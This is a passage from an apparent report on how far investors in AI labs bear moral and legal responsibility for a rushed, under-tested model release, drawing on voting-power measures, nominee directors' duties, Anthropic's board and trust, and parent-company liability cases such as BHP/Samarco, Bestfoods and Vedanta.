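An investor is pivotal if changing its vote would change the result, which here means that exactly two of the other four object. Those four can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and exactly two object in 6 of them, so each investor is pivotal in 37.5% of combinations. This percentage is the Banzhaf measure of voting power, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf.

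Voting power isn't always proportional to the size of a stake. If three investors held 30% each and two held 5% each, any two of the large investors could block a release. The small investors could never change the result with their own votes, though they might still persuade a large one.

The Banzhaf measure treats all combinations as equally likely, which may be badly wrong for a particular vote. Suppose each investor has only a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that exactly two of the other four object is 6 × 0.1² × 0.9², or about 4.9%. By the earlier figures, stopping the release is worth $50 million to the public, so one investor's objection has an expected value of about $2.4 million. If objecting costs that investor $5 million, it can conclude that objecting isn't worthwhile.

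But if three investors objected together, they would secure the whole $50 million at a combined cost of $15 million. So five investors can each calculate correctly and still allow a release that three of them should have stopped.

The Banzhaf measure describes an investor's power before a vote. After the vote, each investor either was pivotal or was not, and if nobody objected, none of them was. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposes a measure of responsibility that allows degrees. A voter's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make theirs pivotal. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes must change before any remaining supporter's vote is pivotal, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's responsibility is 1.

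The table applies this to the five investors.

| Investors who object | Other votes that must change first (k) | Responsibility of each silent investor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1/3 |
| One | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three or more | – | None, because the release does not happen |

These figures don't add up to a fixed total. When two investors object, the other three each bear a responsibility of 1, so a court could not use the figures directly to divide damages.

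The table shows that an objection can matter even if it fails. The first investor to object cannot stop the release, but it raises the responsibility of each silent investor from 1/3 to 1/2. Awkwardly, the formula also lets a silent investor reduce its own responsibility by talking someone else out of objecting. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so we would have to blame the investor separately for persuading the other to stay silent.

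Investors usually have to decide without knowing how the others will vote. Chockler and Halpern account for this kind of uncertainty by defining blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know or ought to know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Because none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

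If each of the other four investors has an even chance of objecting, a silent investor's blame is (1/16 × 1/3) + (4/16 × 1/2) + (6/16 × 1), or about 0.52. If each has only a 10% chance, the blame falls only to about 0.41, although the silent investor's chance of being pivotal falls from 37.5% to 4.9%. By this measure, an investor that expects the others to stay silent still bears most of the blame it would bear if it thought each had an even chance of objecting.

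The measure fits some of the ways people judge groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple test of whether each player had made a difference or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

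### Whom people blame for a vote

Economists and political scientists have studied blame for group decisions with punishment experiments like those on delegation. Björn Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy (2015) had three people vote one after another on how to divide money between themselves and three recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then pay to punish individual voters. They punished voters who had cast the deciding vote for an unfair division significantly more than other voters, and some people seem to have voted strategically so that someone else would cast the deciding vote.

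Chockler and Halpern's measure depends much less on the order of voting. If all three people vote for the unfair division, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the second vote settled the matter. Investors who approve a release one after another might likewise try to avoid giving the decisive approval. But if all of them know about the missing tests, it is hard to see why the second to approve deserves more blame than the first.

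Raymond Duch, Wojtek Przepiorka and Randolph Stevenson (2015) gave people votes of different weights in a similar game. Recipients mainly punished the person who had proposed the unfair division and the one with the most votes. The study found only weak evidence that they punished people for having a veto, or in proportion to their votes. This suggests that people may instinctively blame a veto holder less than its power would justify. They may concentrate on the managers who proposed a release and overlook an investor that could have vetoed it.

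People can also act differently when they are one of many. In an experiment by Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020), participants could accept money in exchange for the death of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed, eight mice died. Participants were significantly more willing to agree in the groups, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would change the outcome explained much of the difference. If half of people agree, there is a 1 in 128 chance that the other seven members all refuse, so one person's refusal will rarely save any mice.

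The five investors are in a similar position when they doubt that anyone else will object. But unlike the participants, they can try to change what the others do.

### Duties to organise

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagined several strangers in an underground train carriage who watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop the attacker if they acted together. Held thought they could be responsible as a collection for failing to do so, because any reasonable person would see what was needed.

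In another of her examples, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and cannot agree on how to free him. Even if they are not responsible for failing to take a particular action, they can be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one. The five investors are in a similar position if some want longer tests and others a limited release.

Critics object that only agents can have duties. A company can be an agent because it has procedures for making and carrying out decisions. Five investors who merely own shares in the same lab have no such procedures, so it is unclear who would have the duty or decide how to perform it.

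Stephanie Collins accepts this objection and argues that when people could prevent a harm only by organising, each of them individually has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. An investor could start by asking the others to meet. If it does its part, it has met its duty even if the others refuse, though they will have failed in theirs.

Even a small chance of persuading the others can make such a meeting worthwhile. By the earlier figures, a joint objection is worth $35 million after the three investors' costs. A meeting with a 20% chance of producing one would therefore be worth $7 million, far more than the few telephone calls would cost.

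Duties to organise may seem too small for the harm, however. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses disasters such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which several people were responsible but their combined responsibility did not seem to cover the whole harm. Collins makes a related point about duties using the Mount Erebus plane crash. If five investors had a duty only to call a meeting, blaming them only for not calling one seems inadequate after an accident that did $6 billion of damage.

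Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that several people can have a joint duty without forming a group agent, because each of them is an agent who can think about what "we" could do. The five investors would then have a joint duty to stop the release, as well as any individual duties to organise. This account comes closer to describing what went wrong. If one investor does all it can and the others refuse, it is less clear who has failed, but the sensible answer is to blame those who refused.

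Collins and Schwenkenbecher disagree about who holds the duty, but they would ask much the same of an investor that has found out about the missing tests. It should tell the other investors and propose that they object together.

### Legal limits on acting together

Under US securities law, investors who act together to buy, hold, vote or sell a listed company's voting shares count as a group. If the group owns more than 5% of a class of those shares, it must publicly disclose its holdings and plans. Investors can usually exchange views without forming a group if they do not commit to acting together. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 2025 that an investor may have to make the fuller disclosures required of active shareholders if it pressures management, for example by making its votes for directors conditional on a change in policy.

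These rules mostly require disclosure and do not forbid investors from cooperating. They also apply to voting shares, so they are a smaller obstacle for Amazon and Google, whose Anthropic shares carry no ordinary voting rights.

Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle for these investors because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing, and Google's own models compete with Claude. If they agreed to keep a Claude model off both their clouds, Anthropic could call it a boycott, and Google would have trouble showing that safety was its only motive.

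Even investors that do not compete with the company can face such claims. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their combined stakes in coal companies to reduce production. The firms denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Investors who jointly campaign to slow an AI lab's releases could face a similar lawsuit.

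Investors can still act within these laws. An investor can tell the lab's board what it knows about the missing tests and ask the board to inform the other investors, who can then decide separately whether to object. Amazon and Google could also each decide independently to tell Anthropic that they will not sell an untested model. An investor can reasonably cite the law for not joining a boycott, but the law is a weak reason for keeping quiet about the missing tests.

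### The Samarco dam

The High Court in London has ruled on the liability of a company that shared control of a business equally with another. The business was Samarco, a Brazilian mining company owned half by the Brazilian company Vale and half by a subsidiary of BHP, an Australian mining group. On 5 November 2015 Samarco's Fundão dam collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste, which killed 19 people, destroyed a village and flowed more than 600 kilometres down the Doce River to the sea.

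O'Farrell's (2025) judgment in *Município de Mariana v BHP* describes years of warning signs. Engineers found serious flaws in the dam's drains in 2009. In 2011 Samarco's board approved a plan to raise production by 38.6%, which meant storing more waste behind the dam. In 2012 Samarco moved part of the dam's crest back, with only a preliminary sketch as the design. In 2013 a consultant advised it to add more drainage, and water seeped through the dam several times.

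More than 600,000 people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP in England over the dam collapse, and both sides accepted that Brazilian law applied. In November 2025 the judge, O'Farrell, held BHP strictly liable as a "polluter", so the claimants did not need to prove fault. To decide who is a polluter, Brazilian courts consider control over the activity, creation of the risk, participation, financing and economic benefit. O'Farrell found that BHP and Vale together were "the directing mind of Samarco", according to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*.

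She also held BHP liable for fault, because it had taken on responsibility for managing Samarco's risks and knew, or should have known, about the poor drainage. BHP had audited Samarco's operations and monitored the findings through a management committee (Hill Dickinson, *English High Court holds BHP liable for Brazilian environmental law breach*).

BHP was therefore liable even though it shared control with Vale. The court also rejected BHP's argument that the victims had to seek compensation from the main polluter first. But O'Farrell (2026), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, confirmed that BHP was not liable to the claimants under Brazilian company law for abusing its power as a controlling shareholder. Linklaters explains that only the controlled company could enforce a controlling shareholder's duties under that law.

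Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an equal owner can bear more responsibility for approving a plan than for failing to order a change. Suppose Samarco needed both owners' consent for major decisions, as equally owned companies often do. BHP could then have stopped the expansion by refusing its consent, so its responsibility for approving it would be 1. Ordering better drainage would have needed Vale's consent too. If neither owner asked for it, each would bear a responsibility of 1/2 for the failure, like the two workers at the chemical plant.

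BHP had also brought a claim against Vale within the English case, and the two companies settled that claim in July 2024 (Fraser, 2026, *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*). They announced that they would share any damages equally. A settlement like this divides the damages between the owners but does not reduce either one's responsibility to the victims.

In January 2026, O'Farrell refused BHP permission to appeal against her findings on liability. Reuters' *UK court blocks BHP appeal over 2015 Brazil dam collapse liability* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal also refused in May, saying there was "ample evidence" for her findings. A refusal by the Court of Appeal normally ends an appeal in England. Reuters expected the trial on damages to begin in April 2027, while Fraser, one of the appeal judges, said it would be in the second part of 2027 and into 2028. BHP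 expects any further trials on damages to finish only after 2030, according to TNOnline's *Corte londrina rejeita pedido da BHP para recorrer de decisão*. In November 2026, the Court of Appeal agreed to hear a dispute over which law firm should represent 442,000 of the claimants, according to Parreiras's *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (2026). This dispute does not affect BHP's liability.

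The court applied Brazilian environmental law, so the case is not a precedent for a claim over an AI accident in California. BHP and Vale also had much more control over Samarco than any outside investor is known to have over OpenAI or Anthropic. A passive fund finances a lab and benefits from it, but BHP also approved Samarco's projects and took charge of managing its risks. The ruling could worry investors who are thinking of organising. If they set up a committee to review a lab's safety tests, they would be doing what Collins and Schwenkenbecher ask, but also taking on the kind of role that helped make BHP liable.

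## Directors appointed by investors

BHP exercised much of its power over Samarco through the directors it appointed to Samarco's board. A director an investor chooses is called a nominee. Unlike observers, nominees can vote, but they are not the investor's delegates. In Delaware, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated, a nominee owes the company the same loyalty as every other director does.

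### Whom a nominee serves

The Delaware Supreme Court set out this rule in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to study the purchase and concluded it would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24 a share. Signal offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The extra $3 a share would have been worth more than $17 million to UOP's minority shareholders.

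The court held that a director who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both companies, and that there is no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. The two directors should have stayed out of the deal entirely unless independent people were negotiating it.

A nominee can also have a conflict of interest over when to sell the company. Trados, a translation software company, had several directors from venture capital funds, which invest in young companies. The funds' preferred shares gave them the first claim on the money from any sale. In 2005 the board sold Trados for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million, the preferred shareholders received $52.2 million and the ordinary shareholders got nothing.

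Delaware's Court of Chancery found in *In re Trados* (2013) that the directors appointed by the funds had wanted to sell and move on, while the ordinary shareholders would have lost nothing by waiting. The directors owed their loyalty to the ordinary shareholders, and they had not handled the sale fairly. They were not liable, but only because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

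### Who can enforce the public purpose

In a public benefit corporation, the duty to balance profit against the public purpose and the interests of those affected falls on the whole board, including nominees, under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018). A nominee therefore cannot defend a vote for a hurried release just by saying that it was good for shareholders. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

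But courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance. A decision is normally safe if the directors were informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Under Delaware law since 2020, owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict over the balance, unless it would in an ordinary company.

The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) allows only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company to sue directors for neglecting the balance that § 365(a) requires. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

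Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that no venture firm owned more than 2% of Anthropic before its listing, and that the company wanted to stop any one investor from having too much control. A venture firm would therefore have needed other shareholders to join it to reach the 2% required to sue. Amazon and Google could each have sued alone, because the law counts all outstanding shares, including those without votes. The listing lowered the threshold to $2 million of shares, so even a small fund can now sue. At Anthropic's current value of about $2 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $40 billion.

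The independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors seems unable to sue over the balance, because its single share, which has no economic rights, doesn't meet either threshold. It can, however, remove the directors it elects. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance either, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that being a public benefit corporation does not make the company's directors directly accountable to the public.

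Groups of shareholders that have held enough of Anthropic's equity for long enough can also help to enforce the trust's own duties, as can the company itself, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust. So although Amazon and Google gave up ordinary votes, they may still be able to protect the public through legal powers that the public itself lacks. But a shareholder that expects to profit from a rushed release has little reason to sue over it.

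### Information, competitors and recusal

Investors often want a board seat for the information it provides. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that an investor is generally entitled to the same information as its director if everyone understands that the director represents the investor. The investor must not use that information against the company, as Signal did. A fund with no AI products can usually comply. A cloud company that builds rival models would find this harder, because executives who have heard a competitor's release date cannot forget it when they plan their own.

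A nominee may also need to pass information from the investor to the lab's board. Suppose Backer T had a nominee on the board, and T's engineers told her that the testing jobs had stopped early. T might want her to keep quiet to avoid annoying a large customer, but as a director of the lab she ought to tell the rest of the board. The two directors in *Weinberger* were at fault partly because they hid what they knew from UOP's other directors.

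Someone who sits on the boards of two companies creates an interlocking directorship. The Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, forbids this if the companies compete and are large enough. Officials have argued that it also bars an investment firm from putting different people on the boards of two competitors. ICONIQ Capital has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. It would therefore risk breaking the law if it took a board seat at each.

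Reid Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI's non-profit. He was also a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which built a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying that he wanted to avoid conflicts with Greylock's investments in companies that might use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had not appointed him to OpenAI's board, but he also had a duty to serve Microsoft's interests, and anything he learned about a dangerous OpenAI model could have mattered to Microsoft.

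Shivon Zilis left OpenAI's board at about the same time, when Elon Musk was setting up a rival lab, xAI. She was an executive at Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and had children with him. Musk had given money to OpenAI but had no right to appoint a director. A rule that covered only investors' nominees would therefore have missed her tie to him, one of the closest on that board.

These departures removed conflicts of interest but also shrank the board. After another director, Will Hurd, left to run for president, the board had six members instead of nine. Four directors were enough to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but on a board of nine they would have needed a fifth.

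Directors with a conflict can instead recuse themselves by leaving the room for the relevant discussion and not voting. This works well when conflicts are rare. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 because Google was entering so many of Apple's businesses that he would have had to miss large parts of its meetings. An Amazon executive on Anthropic's board would have a similar problem, since almost every important decision at Anthropic affects how much computing it buys and what Amazon can sell.

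### The Spark Capital partner on Anthropic's board

Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, has been the only outside investor on Anthropic's board since the listing, according to HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*. Spark led Anthropic's $450 million Series C round in May 2023 and contributed $75 million of it. Anthropic created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones to fill, so that the board would hear their views directly. Spark's stake, about 0.55% of the company, is now worth about $11 billion by the Financial Times' calculation. Amazon has a far larger stake but no board seat.

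Razavi holds no Anthropic shares in her own name. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that she also disclaims beneficial ownership of Spark's shares, although she helps manage several of the funds that hold them. Such disclaimers are common, and she could still gain from the shares because venture partners usually receive part of their funds' profits. If an early launch raised Anthropic's value by 1%, Spark's stake would gain $110 million. No public account suggests that Razavi has pushed Anthropic to release anything early.

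Accounts of the prospectus name five other directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* A seventh director, Jay Kreps, left in May, and those accounts do not name a replacement.

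Since the listing, Razavi seems to depend on different people for her seat. None of Anthropic's five classes of shares belongs specifically to the investors who could once fill it. Stokel-Walker points out that the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, now decide who gets the three seats that the trust does not control. If hers is one of them, the seven founders who can replace her include two managers she supervises.

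Razavi could also have the deciding vote. After Kreps left the board, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston counted three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders (Razavi and the two Amodeis). If the trust's three appointees wanted to delay a release and the Amodeis did not, Razavi would decide the outcome, because a proposal needs four of the six votes. Kingston's count is uncertain. Anthropic said in April that the trust had appointed a majority, and Kingston later thought the company was probably counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's appointees.

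### The duty to monitor

Directors can only discuss dangers they hear about, so Delaware courts have developed a duty to monitor the company, starting with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing serious problems to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. A Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for ordinary carelessness, but not for breaching this duty.

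In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products were contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and Blue Bell had to recall all its products. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but these never reached the board. The court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

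Controlling dangerous models is surely as important to an AI lab as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If a lab's board had no way of hearing about something like OpenAI's June alert, its directors could be in the same position as Blue Bell's. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so a shareholder would probably have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored a warning, which is much harder.

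The duty protects people outside the company only indirectly. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety. The directors' insurers agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle the case, and the money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

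Courts have mostly applied directors' duty to monitor to companies that broke the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to monitor the risk of its mortgage investments, because taking business risks is part of a bank's work. Courts might also see skipping a safety test that no law requires as a business risk. But in 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab that skips a test promised in its framework may be breaking the law.

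The difference between harm to the company and harm to outsiders can change what a board should do. In the invented case, finishing the tests would prevent $60 million of expected harm. If the lab expected to pay for only a sixth of the damage from an accident, finishing the tests would save it only $10 million, no more than the delay would cost. A board that considered only the company would have no financial reason to wait. Directors of a public benefit corporation also have to consider the other $50 million of harm, but the people who would suffer it cannot sue to make them do so.

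### When a nominee stays silent

Suppose S's nominee reads that half the test results are missing and says nothing at the board meeting. She is to blame for her silence even if S wanted it, because she accepted a director's duties to the company. Whether S is also to blame depends on what it did.

If S told its director to keep quiet, both are to blame, and S might also be legally liable for knowingly helping her breach her duty. If she showed S the report and S did nothing, S is to blame for not using its own veto. If she hid the report from S, S is to blame only if it had been careless, for instance by appointing someone who had no time to read board papers.

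Investors that leave their nominees alone are less likely to be liable for what those nominees do as directors. In *Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* (1990), a bank had nominated two of its employees as directors of a finance company that failed. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from New Zealand, held that the bank was not liable for their alleged negligence, because as directors they were working for the finance company.

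That rule gives investors a reason not to instruct their nominees, but an investor can influence a nominee without instructions. If S pays its nominee a bonus based on the value of its shares and has never asked her about safety, she can guess that S would rather she didn't hold up a release. S then shares responsibility for her silence, since it chose her and gave her a reason to stay quiet.

### Discipline and the mission

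Supporters say investor directors keep managers honest. An investor who has sat on many boards knows how managers hide bad news and doesn't depend on the chief executive for her salary. OpenAI's board had no investor nominee when it dismissed Altman, and it badly misjudged how staff and backers would react. An experienced investor might have warned the other directors about that reaction, but she might also have told Altman about their plan.

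But a company can find experienced directors who do not represent investors. The trust appointed Hastings, who ran Netflix for many years. He and Liddell each have only 9,410 shares, received as stock awards. Still, they are not completely separate from Anthropic's investors. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, as did Liddell and his wife for up to $3 million.

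Investor directors can also be too trusting. In a Forbes profile published in Greek in Philenews' *Αυτή είναι η λίστα του Μίδα του Forbes για το 2026*, Razavi said that Dario Amodei is never wrong. She meant his sales forecasts, which have been remarkably accurate, not safety. Still, a director whose firm has made billions by trusting a chief executive may find it hard to doubt him on other matters.

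The directors appointed by the trust have loyalties too. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* predicted in 2023 that they would not easily forget who had nominated them or why. This loyalty is less worrying when the board is deciding about a release, because the trustees are not supposed to have a financial interest in it.

An investor director is most useful when the same thing would hurt both investors and the public, such as a chief executive lying to the board or the theft of a model. A fund with $11 billion at stake then has good reason to ask hard questions. She is least useful when the board is deciding whether to release a model early, because her fund would share in the profits while outsiders would bear most of the risk. Anthropic's decision to keep its investor director off the safety committee therefore makes sense. Filling the empty seat with someone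 independent would make even more sense, so that she does not have the deciding vote when the board is split on safety.

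## When the law makes one company answerable for another it controls

Directors owe their duties to the company, so outsiders harmed by an AI lab usually have to sue the lab itself. If it can't pay in full, they normally can't collect the rest from its shareholders. Suppose the accident in the invented case does $6 billion of damage and the lab has $2 billion in assets and insurance. The victims would not recover the other $4 billion, and each investor would lose at most what it had invested.

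Limited liability protects a company that owns all of another company as well as a fund that owns a thousandth of it. Delaware's company statute makes one exception, for shareholders who are liable because of their own conduct.

Judges can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means treating a company and its owner as one. They rarely do so, and usually only if the owner has dominated the company and misused it, for instance to commit fraud. Warning signs include mixing the company's money with the owner's or leaving the company with far too little capital for its business. Backer S's veto falls well short of domination, and investing in a genuine AI business is not misuse. Backer T and Fund P face even less risk. Outside investors are therefore more at risk from rules that make them liable for their own conduct or power.

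### Running the dangerous part of the business

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) is the leading American case on direct involvement. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to take over a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant was already polluting its surroundings and continued to do so. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. Officials then found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste. The government sued CPC under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes anyone who operated a polluting facility pay to clean it up.

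The trial judge held CPC liable largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, CPC was directly liable only if it had operated the plant, not just the subsidiary. An operator has to direct work "specifically related to" the pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules. That definition would include a saboteur who crept in at night to release poison, but not a parent that only elected the board.

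Some of CPC's officials also held posts at the subsidiary. Courts presume that such people are wearing their "subsidiary hats" when they do the subsidiary's work, although the presumption weakens if they act against the subsidiary's interests and for the parent's benefit. The Court said that a parent could monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. It would become one if its own agent's actions at the plant were "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

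CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, may have crossed that line. He had no post at the subsidiary but told it how to answer regulators. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine his role more closely.

CERCLA covers hazardous waste, not AI accidents, but the same reasoning could apply to a lab. When S's nominee votes on a release as a director of the lab, she is acting for the lab. If a partner at S who has no post at the lab tells its engineers which tests to skip, he can only be acting for S. T is physically closer to the danger because the model runs on its machines, but keeping servers running is not a decision about testing. T would look more like CPC if it had placed engineers inside the lab who helped decide which tests to run. P does nothing that could count as operating the lab, and neither does S if it simply does not use its veto.

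### Taking on a duty of care

English judges have applied the ordinary law of negligence to parent companies. Under that law, anyone who breaches a duty of care to others must pay for the resulting harm. *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), decided by the Court of Appeal, was one of the first cases in which an employee won at trial against his employer's parent company.

David Chandler loaded bricks in Uxbridge for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. His employer also made asbestos on the site, in a factory with open sides, and the dust drifted to where he worked. About 50 years later he developed asbestosis, a lung disease. His employer no longer existed and its insurance didn't cover the disease, so he sued its parent company, Cape.

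Cape knew that the dust was escaping. It employed a doctor who researched asbestos diseases, and it gave the subsidiary instructions about its products. The judges held that a parent can owe a duty to its subsidiary's employees in circumstances that include these four together:

- The two companies' businesses are the same in the relevant respect.
- The parent knows more about some aspect of health and safety in the industry, or should.
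- The parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe.
- The parent should foresee that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them.

Cape was liable for failing to advise its subsidiary on precautions. Chandler did not have to show that Cape usually intervened in health and safety. A habit of intervening in production or funding could be enough to show that the subsidiary relied on Cape. A company closely involved in another's business therefore can't avoid liability just by keeping quiet when something goes wrong.

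If T also built AI models and its engineers knew that the lab's tests had stopped early, T would meet the first three conditions. It would probably not meet the fourth unless it had advised the lab on safety before, because otherwise the lab would have no reason to rely on it.

The UK Supreme Court took up the same question in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019). More than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the operator of a copper mine and its English parent, Vedanta, saying that the mine had been discharging toxic material into their water since 2005. Vedanta argued that the case did not belong in England. The judges said that owning a majority of a company's shares may enable a parent to take control but "does not impose any duty on the parent to do so". Whether the parent has a duty depends on how far it has used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the subsidiary's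 management. *Case Comment*, by three lawyers at the firm CMS (Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank, 2019), quotes both passages.

Vedanta had published material in which it took responsibility for environmental standards at its subsidiaries and described how it enforced them. The judges thought this was enough on its own to make the villagers' case arguable. The companies settled the claims, so no court decided whether Vedanta had owed the villagers a duty, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)*.

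Some 42,500 Nigerians brought a similar claim against Royal Dutch Shell over leaks from pipelines that its subsidiary operated in the Niger Delta. Two lower courts found that they had no arguable case against the parent, but the UK Supreme Court's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* (2021) disagreed. The claimants listed four ways in which a parent could come to owe a duty:

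1. It takes over the management of the dangerous activity, or shares it.
2. It gives bad advice, or issues faulty safety policies that the subsidiary follows as a matter of course.
3. It issues safety policies and takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow them.
4. It claims to supervise the subsidiary, even if it doesn't.

The UK Supreme Court treated these as convenient headings rather than separate tests. It found an arguable case under the first and third, and did not rule on the others. The claimants had alleged that Shell imposed detailed technical standards, received monthly safety reports and tied its executives' pay partly to the subsidiary's performance. The judges called control "just a starting point", because a subsidiary can keep legal control of its business while the parent's staff manage part of it in practice. The court allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide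 whether Shell was liable.

The fourth route is unusual because a company can create a duty by what it says. Suppose S tells the lab's customers that it reviews every release, but has never opened a test report. By failing to review this release, S could then have breached a responsibility it took on in public. Critics could make a similar argument about Microsoft, which described in 2023 how its joint board with OpenAI reviewed new models. Microsoft was never OpenAI's parent, but the English judges have said that no special test applies to parents, so a backer without a majority stake could in principle owe a duty too. P has not taken on a safety role or claimed to have one.

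Under a comparable American rule, someone who takes on safety work for another can owe a duty to the people that work is meant to protect. But in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) the California Supreme Court applied the rule narrowly. Women with silicone breast implants had sued Dow Chemical, which owned half of the manufacturer and had tested silicones for it. The court held that Dow Chemical owed them no duty. A backer that shares general research with a lab therefore faces less risk of liability in California than one that agrees to check a particular model before its release.

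### Control persons in US securities law

Under the US Securities Act of 1933 and Securities Exchange Act of 1934, someone who controls a company that breaks securities law can be liable along with it. The Securities and Exchange Commission defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means, so someone can have control without using it.

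Courts disagree about whether having the power to control a company is enough for liability. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the federal appeals court in New York also requires some culpable participation in the violation, while the one that covers California does not. The Eighth Circuit, based in St Louis, takes a middle position. The defendant must have actually exercised control over the company in general, but need only have had the power to control the transaction in question.

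Even where the power to control is enough, a defendant can still avoid liability. Under the 1934 law, it has a defence if it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Under the 1933 law, it has one if it didn't know the relevant facts and had no reasonable ground to believe they existed. An investor with inside information about a lab would find both defences harder to use.

Suppose a listed lab falsely tells investors that it always completes its safety tests, and its shares collapse when the truth comes out. S's veto might be evidence of control, but blocking one kind of decision is much less than directing the company. T could put commercial pressure on the lab, but courts have usually not treated such pressure from a lender or customer as control. P has no power to direct anything. Even if S or T counted as a control person, only people who had traded the lab's securities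 could recover their losses under these laws, which would exclude someone whose hospital lost its records in a cyberattack.

### Decisive influence in EU competition law

European competition law can make an investor pay for a company's wrongdoing even if the investor had no part in it. The main case about a financial investor is *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021).

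In July 2005 funds run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought Prysmian, an Italian maker of power cables. Prysmian belonged to a cartel that divided cable projects among its members. In 2014 the European Commission fined Prysmian about €105 million and made Goldman jointly liable for €37 million of that, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Parental liability of investment funds for cartel practices* (2021).

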